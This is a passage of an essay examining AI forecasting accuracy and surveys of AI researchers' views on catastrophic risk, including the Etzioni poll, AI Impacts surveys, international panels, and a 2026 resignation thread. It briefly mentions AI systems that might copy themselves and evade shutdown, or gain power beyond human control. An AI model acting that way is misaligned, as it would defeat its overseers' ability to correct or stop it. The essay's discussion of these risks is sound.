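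This is some of the best evidence that knowing about AI helps to predict it, but there were only four questions, and they were closely related, since faster progress in language models would affect the answers to all of them. In climate technology, specialists were less accurate than superforecasters. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields, specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did, so their greater accuracy on AI seems to reflect enthusiasm for their own subject more than superior knowledge.

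### The expert panel and the results of 2026

In 2025 the institute began a longer test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the same people make new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so the panel does not test working researchers alone. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

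One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040 and, according to AIGazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, only 20% by 2030. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, the 2040 forecast has a squared error of 0.16 and the 2030 forecast has one of 0.64. Events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't prove that the experts were badly wrong.

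But the panel's other answers missed in the same direction. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a test of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, so a model could gain several points by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain that the panel expected to take five years.

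METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The spring 2026 survey round asked what this measure would be by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

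In the same round, specialists no longer seemed to be ahead of skilled outsiders. Superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on society about twice as much as experts had. People who are good at forecasting in general seem to have been slow to take AI seriously but then caught up, while the public still lagged behind.

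Younger enthusiasts did better than either group in one contest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey at the start of that year. Most had some experience in AI, but not much. They were readers of a newsletter and an account on X, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for an extremely hard mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated AI by 20 points on cybersecurity and overestimated it by seven points on a programming test.

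They were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus were similarly uneven in an earlier contest, underestimating benchmark scores but overestimating computing power and the number of research papers, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Someone who correctly predicts what AI can do may therefore still be wrong about its effects, even one year ahead.

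AI systems have also become good general forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems by 20 points a question on Metaculus. In summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, which is too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The forecaster de Neufville, who had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

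### Forecasts of decades and of extinction

Doing well on these short-term questions doesn't show that someone can be trusted on the long-term ones, since people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree about whether benchmarks matter. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no link between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe. In Epoch AI's contest, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

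Waiting won't show which group predicts extinction better, either. If humanity reaches 2100, the specialists who said 3% will have a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and the superforecasters who said 0.4% will have one of 0.000016, both nearly perfect scores. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally credible should then be about 50.7% confident in the lower one.

The tournament's estimates may also be less reliable than they look. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller for specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The specialists were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of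 them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Medium-term forecasts are more promising, because people can still learn from the results. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, described a rapid advance to superintelligence and dated nearly every step. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions and found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They have an interest in the result, but they published the figures that critics would need to check it.

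In 2021, before joining OpenAI, Kokotajlo had already written an account of the years to 2026 that anticipated chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the technical forecasts held up but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks this weakness will matter more from now on, because governments and the economy increasingly determine what happens with AI, and extrapolating benchmark scores does not predict political events such as elections.

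The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and could change their minds about this risk, such as whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Even the best questions were likely to close only a small part of the gap. The sceptics mostly expected such a disaster to take much longer than the worried specialists did, and no result due by 2030 could give them much evidence about that.

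## What researchers as a body think

In May 2015, after Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had warned about AI, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam answered them by collecting the opinions of AI researchers. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a reply to Naam's list, lists senior professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a coming singularity.

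In a field of many thousands, it is easy to find a dozen eminent people with nearly any opinion, so two lists of experts with opposing views can both be accurate. Counting a few answers is not much more reliable. In *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, MacDonald counted ten AI specialists who had answered that question on a website. Eight thought it unlikely or extremely unlikely, one thought it likely and one nearly certain. MacDonald concluded that experts don't think AI is an existential threat, even though two of the ten did, and ten volunteers can't represent a profession.

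To find out what the profession believes, someone has to list its members, ask all of them or a random sample the same question, and get answers from most. People who survey AI researchers have usually compiled a reasonable list, but in the large surveys most of the people on it did not reply.

### Etzioni's poll

In 2016 Etzioni tried to replace the lists with a poll. That March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, sent it anonymously on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. AAAI elects fellows for contributions usually made over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces this question, the only one in the poll. Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5%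 chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, in an article whose subtitle promised that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. He got from dates to threats by describing 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which put 92.5% of the respondents on his side. He had practical reasons for doubt. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for eighth-graders, and Inverse reported that none of 8,000 teams scored above 60%. (The institute's own program scored above 90% on such an exam three years later.)

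Dafoe and Russell defended Bostrom in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger. Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni was counting one of the field's best-known worriers as unworried. Bostrom would have fallen into the same group, since he had written that researchers' typical dates gave too little weight to late arrival. His book also didn't depend on superintelligence coming soon. He argued that the problem might be hard enough to need work well in advance, much as climate change needs attention now even though its worst effects are decades away. Two advocates of safety research had made a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), noting that they expected human-level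 AI later than most AI scientists did.

Etzioni also complained that pessimists ignore AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell compared this complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

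Etzioni's response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk using data.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, since a question about timing can't measure fear. But they handled their own numbers loosely. They suggested that Etzioni's headline could equally have said that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but choosing a date range on a form isn't the same as calling something inevitable. They also contrasted Etzioni's poll with Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be, on balance, bad or extremely bad for humanity. Only 29 of the hundred had replied, so "more than half"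 could have been as few as 15 people. The two were also not quite neutral, since Dafoe was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

### The people who didn't answer

Etzioni's poll got answers from 41% of the fellows, a high rate for this kind of research, and it still leaves a great deal unknown. Suppose a fraction *r* of a group answers a survey, and a share *p* of those people hold some opinion. The share in the whole group is then

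*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*,

where *q* is the share among the people who stayed silent, which nobody knows. In Etzioni's poll, a quarter of 80 respondents, or 20 people, said "never". If none of the other 113 fellows agreed with them, the share among all fellows was 20 out of 193, or 10.4%. If all of them did, it was 133 out of 193, or 68.9%. The same calculation puts the 75% in Dafoe and Russell's imaginary headline anywhere between 31% and 90%.

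The truth is very unlikely to be at either extreme. Where it lies depends on why people didn't reply. If they were busy, the 80 answers are a fair guide. If fellows who thought superintelligence was nonsense deleted the email, the poll understates the number of sceptics. It could plausibly overstate the number too, for instance if people who are tired of science fiction enjoyed the chance to vote against it.

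A larger survey doesn't solve this. With a couple of thousand answers, the random error on a percentage is only about two points, but that figure assumes that the people who answered are like the people who didn't. When only one person in twenty replies, the formula above gives limits too far apart to be useful, so the survey's reliability depends on how the surveyors recruited people and whether they checked who was missing. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, paid its respondents and said little about the topic in its invitations, so that people with strong feelings about AI risk would not be more likely to open them. About 15% of the people it invited in 2023 took part.

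### Surveys from 2014 to 2023

Dafoe and Russell were defending a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller published in 2014. The survey went to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors. Of these, 170 replied. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

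Müller and Bostrom also asked people to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, participants in the general AI conferences put 24% on it, the most cited authors 8%, and the Greek association's members 6%. The figure usually quoted for the whole survey is 18%, but it averages a mix of groups found only in this survey. The general AI participants were more than twice as likely to reply as the most cited authors, which raised the average. People who work on general AI expect it soonest, as the corrected comparison of old predictions showed, and in this survey they also gave catastrophe the highest probability.

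AI Impacts surveyed a more clearly defined group, people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the last round, which had 2,778 respondents and almost the same questions as the earlier two. Choosing experts by publication is easier to check than choosing them by reputation. But it includes students with one paper and leaves out many people at frontier AI companies, who know the newest systems and publish less than they used to.

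In 2022, the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes this shift and warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field and to answer the survey. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the change, though the 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals rather than two.

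The forecasts of disaster barely changed. In each of the three rounds, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Oddly, researchers moved their forecast for the arrival of these machines 13 years earlier without becoming any more or less worried about them. Perhaps 5% is just what people write when they think something is unlikely but wouldn't rule it out.

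### How to get a different headline

The most interesting thing about the 2022 answers on extremely bad outcomes is how widely they varied. A quarter of the respondents put the chance at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. The median was 5%, and the mean was 14% because a minority gave very high figures. A writer could worry readers by accurately reporting that nearly half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, or reassure them by reporting, just as accurately, that the typical researcher sees a 95% chance of avoiding it, but either statement alone would leave out how much researchers differ.

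Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents to the 2023 survey put the probability of extinction at 5% or more. Half also put it at 5% or less. The critics in the article objected that asking people for this probability promotes the idea of extinction, and they distrusted AI Impacts' links to effective altruism. The first objection has some merit, since a person who has never thought about extinction still has to give a number. But respondents could answer zero, and many did.

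Small changes in a question's wording have large effects on the answers. In 2022 AI Impacts asked one group of respondents how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It asked another group how likely it was that people's *inability to control* AI would cause this. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable, but the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Each group had only about 150 people, so chance may explain some of the difference. Naming a mechanism also makes an event easier to imagine, and people tend to think events are more likely when they can imagine them easily.

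The dates have the same problem. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outdo people at every *task*, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they should be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Most people quote the 2047 figure.

Even the 2047 figure depends partly on statisticians' choices. Each respondent gave only three points, for example the probabilities of the event in 10, 20 and 40 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and then combine the curves into one, and that both steps require judgment.

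Survey organisers sometimes misreport what they asked. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose forecasts came up in the comparison with superforecasters, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) showed that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to what had happened. The two can differ a lot. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and who expects everyone to recognise it if it comes, should think it most likely that almost nobody will choose that scenario. Another expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and still answer 23% because they expect some colleagues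 to exaggerate. The institute corrected its report, but Gizmodo had already taken the figure as the experts' odds on the rapid progress that technology leaders were promising, and used it as evidence that experts disagreed with those leaders.

### Asking about worries

Several teams have tried to avoid these problems by not asking for forecasts. The largest such survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. The team wanted to find out whether "a few powerful voices" in public debate represent the people who do the research. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the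 people invited. Three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and this result drew the most attention. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or bad judgment (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 5.1% worried most about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers regard AI as a normal technology, and offer the 3% as a corrective to the attention that the media and governments give to extinction.

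The 3% doesn't contradict the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which describes the team's method, states that the answers are valuable as a record of what researchers worry about now, not as predictions.

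The figures also depend on how the team sorted the answers. It read 3,718 of them by hand and sorted them into 51 categories. If each answer had gone into only one category, the average category would have had about 2%, so existential risk, with 3%, was slightly above average. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%. Combining the two to count people who fear losing control of AI gives up to 7%, about as many as worried most about jobs. (The figure could be lower because the team allowed up to three categories per answer.) Merging categories wouldn't make extinction the main worry, since malicious use and misuse would also form a much larger category together, but the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers take extinction seriously.

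The survey also compared researchers' views with those of the British public. Asked to choose AI's likely harms from a list, both groups picked the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, against 28% of the public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw them as roughly equal. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, but the British researchers in the sample answered much like the others.

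Two other surveys found the same difference. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, most of whom it found through conferences, and a large sample of the public. About 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Both groups wanted more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a team led by Bao grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their answers to many questions about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public. The view that AI has both high risks and high benefits is probably the best short description of the profession in those years, and it fits neither the cheerful researchers on Naam's list nor the frightened ones on the counter-list.

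People who think a technology is worthless or immoral rarely make a career of it, so researchers' optimism about AI's benefits partly reflects who becomes a researcher.

In 2025, an AAAI panel of about two dozen researchers published a report on the future of AI research, which included a survey with 475 respondents. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. AI companies were also changing how they trained models, most notably by rewarding them for reasoning through problems, so the result was not a verdict on the industry's plans, though news reports often treated it as one. A respondent could have been right about the approaches used in 2024 and still have underestimated the models of 2026.

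The AAAI's respondents also had to choose between pursuing general AI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 77% chose the second. Few people would probably choose an unacceptable balance, so this result is not very informative. A third question was more useful, with 70% opposing a halt to research aimed at general AI until people can fully control such systems.

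### What has changed by 2026

Nearly all of these answers are now old. People still quote the University College London survey as what AI researchers think, although Tech Brew noted as early as April 2025 that it predated reasoning models. It also predated the AI proofs of famous theorems, which most researchers had not expected for decades, and the spread of AI agents through the companies' own research.

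Researchers' opinions do seem to have moved, but the surveys that suggest this asked different questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Less than two years earlier, 70% of respondents to the AAAI's survey opposed a halt. Some of the difference may reflect a change of mind. However, the AAAI described a halt of indefinite length, while "slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a delay of a few months to a ban, so a person could consistently say no to the AAAI and yes to the newer survey. To find out how much opinion has changed, someone would have to put the AAAI's wording to the same kind of people again.

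*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gives one academic AI researcher's impression of how academics' views on the future of AI have changed. At a meeting at Asilomar in California in 2017, the academics were reluctant to speculate about the distant future because the field's earlier promises had embarrassed it. In October 2026 the same researcher went to a meeting of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where the main topic was AI that improves itself. According to the paper, academics remain somewhat more cautious than others, but it is now very hard to find a concrete task they are confident AI won't manage soon. Some say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, and "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". People who attend a safety organisation's meeting are more worried than most of their colleagues, so this account is better evidence of what academics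 expect than of how worried they are.

The expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute is more systematic, because the same people answer repeatedly. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters mostly expect it to involve errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. They thought a global catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly. The public is gloomier than experts about whether AI is worth having but thinks a major AI disaster much less likely than experts do, so neither group can be described simply as more or less worried.

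"Experts" in 2026 headlines often means people who don't do AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed about 350 foreign policy specialists on AI's future, and they feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to supervise them. The respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from September, work in national security. Their median best guess for the arrival of general AI was 2032, and 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050. These are sensible people to ask about regulation and war. But their guesses about when general AI will arrive presumably come from reading what AI researchers and company executives say, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of those views.

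In the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their signatures are much better evidence that they mean what they say than anonymous survey answers would be, but they don't show how many colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

### Committees

A survey shows how many researchers hold each view, but not why. The alternative is to bring a group of researchers together to review the evidence and publish their conclusions. Scientists have long done this for climate change, and there have now been several attempts to do it for AI.

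The AAAI held an early panel in 2008 and 2009. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chose about two dozen well-established AI researchers, including Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met at Asilomar and reported that they were on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. They also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute requested in its open letter six years later. Their summary didn't include how many members dissented, or how strongly. Because Horvitz picked the panel from the society's most successful members, a critic could fairly object that it was likely to reflect what established researchers already thought.

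Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. About thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. Governments approve the summaries of the United Nations' climate reports line by line. Without that step, the AI report is quicker to write but easier for a government to ignore.

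The writers make no policy recommendations, and they describe disagreements among experts without polling them. The 2025 edition noted broad agreement that the AI systems of the time couldn't cause a loss of human control. It said some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This approach is honest and keeps minority views from being lost in an average, but an official can't tell whether "some" means half the field or five people. A survey could supply that number, and the surveyors and the report's writers would benefit from using each other's work more.

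One objection to the report is that its chair, Bengio, has signed public warnings about extinction and a call to prohibit superintelligence. Another is to its subject. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the science of AI safety gives speculative, long-term risks priority over immediate ones that affect some people more than others. The report does cover bias, privacy, fraud and jobs, so the complaint applies only in part. But its remit is risk, and a reader who wanted a balanced account of what AI is good for would have to look elsewhere. A chair without strong opinions on the danger might reassure sceptics, though there are probably few such researchers of Bengio's standing left.

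The United Nations has gone furthest in setting rules for who may sit on such a body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposes members, aiming for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, having objected that governing AI was not the UN's role.

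The limit of two per country and per employer keeps any government or company from dominating the panel, and gives a say to countries that will have to live with AI systems they had no part in building. But a few companies, mostly American, employ a large share of the people who have worked with the most capable models, and the limit will keep nearly all of those people off the panel.

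## Researchers who become public figures

Working researchers can reach the public by sitting on an international panel, signing a public letter, or resigning and explaining why on television. For a few weeks in September 2026, the best-known person in the debate about AI was a 27-year-old researcher whom hardly anyone outside the frontier AI companies had heard of before. Critics who want researchers to lead the debate might welcome such attention, but reporters and audiences choose among researchers for many of the same reasons they choose celebrities.

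In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell, an American scholar of science communication, studied scientists who had become familiar to the general public, such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the chemist Linus Pauling. She found that they tended to share five traits: they had a hot topic and a credible reputation, and they were controversial, articulate and colourful. Only the reputation depends on research, and that research can be on a different subject from the one the scientist is known for discussing in public. William Shockley, another of her cases, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the transistor and then used his fame to promote theories about race and intelligence. A careful researcher with moderate views and a dull manner has little chance of becoming a public figure, however good the work is.

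### The warnings of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton had all five traits when he left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The newspaper's story implied that he had left to criticise Google. Hinton publicly corrected this, saying he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly.

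That March, the pause letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hinton did not sign it, but he did sign the May statement on extinction, which was 22 words long and proposed no remedy. This made it easy for people who disagreed about remedies to sign together, including the heads of companies that had no intention of pausing. It also means readers can't tell from a signature alone what the signer wanted done about the risk.

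Some researchers objected at once. Andrew Ng responded to the statement in a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks instead. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, said that her loudest colleagues did not speak for the field. The *Nature* editorial that annoyed Huw Price similarly complained that talk of doomsday let a rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

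The surveys of researchers partly support this objection. Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, well above the median in the AI Impacts surveys, but many respondents also gave 10% or more. An unrepresentative view can still be right. Ng seems to have understood this, because he later recorded a conversation with Hinton in which they agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus about the risks, as climate scientists have.

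### Pacing the Frontier

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covers the largest statement by company staff, published on 28 July 2026. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. Governments and companies may then need to slow development. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would carry on, and nobody currently has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier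 of automated AI development".

In July 2026, the letter's signatories wanted a way to slow down AI that automates AI research, rather than AI in general, in case people need it later. They did not ask anyone to slow down then, or promise to do so themselves. According to the headline on Stan's article, they had asked Washington "for a way to slow AI down", which is just about accurate. The article explains further down that the letter was "not a call to stop", but someone who read only the headline could easily have missed this.

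The personal comments published with the statement show that its signatories wanted different things. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. This matters because a company will only agree to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". A signature alone doesn't show whether someone agrees more with Schulman or with Gao.

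Signing was also fairly safe, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive and several co-founders, and some employees may have found it more awkward not to sign. The chief scientists' signatures are more informative, because these scientists presumably knew how close their companies were to automating research and were asking for tools that a government could later use to restrain those companies.

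### Jacob Coxon's thread

Six weeks later, on the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had never spoken publicly about his fears before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, and the first of the seven was his first post on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that it had 169 million views by 13 September, though X counts views rather than people, so far fewer people read it. By comparison, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", his post got about 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 got about 1 million.

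In the thread, Coxon said he expected AI systems that "can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also described his colleagues' views, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". In his account, many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but thought they must get to superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He argued that a private company should not be making this gamble.

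Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. This is a little unfair, because he hoped American companies would agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he gave no details, and he addressed his final appeal to other researchers, who can refuse to take part, unlike most of his readers.

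Coxon was well placed to know how fast models were improving, because he had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He could also hear what colleagues said in private. He had not worked on alignment, so he had no special knowledge of whether the safety teams would succeed. In an interview with TIME, reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that no single breakthrough had made him leave, but that he had concluded that things were speeding up and that "they're not under control".

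Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls Coxon a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he apparently meant that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible. Someone who thinks the race is unavoidable could accept everything Coxon reported and still reject that conclusion.

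Nearly all the headlines called him an Anthropic researcher, although he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. He told Mills he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo repeats that figure but also cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months, and mentions critics who say six weeks. By any of these figures, his description of OpenAI is based on much longer experience than his description of Anthropic.

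### The replies from Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, replied within hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to".

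Reporters mostly led with Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction, but his remark about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is better evidence. The remark concerns his own work, and he is one of the few people who would know. The chance of extinction also depends on what rival companies and governments do and on how superintelligent systems behave, and nobody has observed any of that yet. Stanciuc rightly calls the 10% a personal estimate.

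Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. A person could agree with Hubinger and still think humanity will very probably reach 2031. The summary at the top of paddo's post changes Hubinger's estimate to "over 10% this decade", which is a much more alarming claim.

Other colleagues backed Coxon. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution". Their agreement is strong evidence that Coxon correctly described what people inside the companies believe, because each of them could report those beliefs at first hand. It is much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, because people who work at the same few companies and read the same papers tend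 to arrive at the same opinions. Goldman's point about experts who are not independent applies to them.

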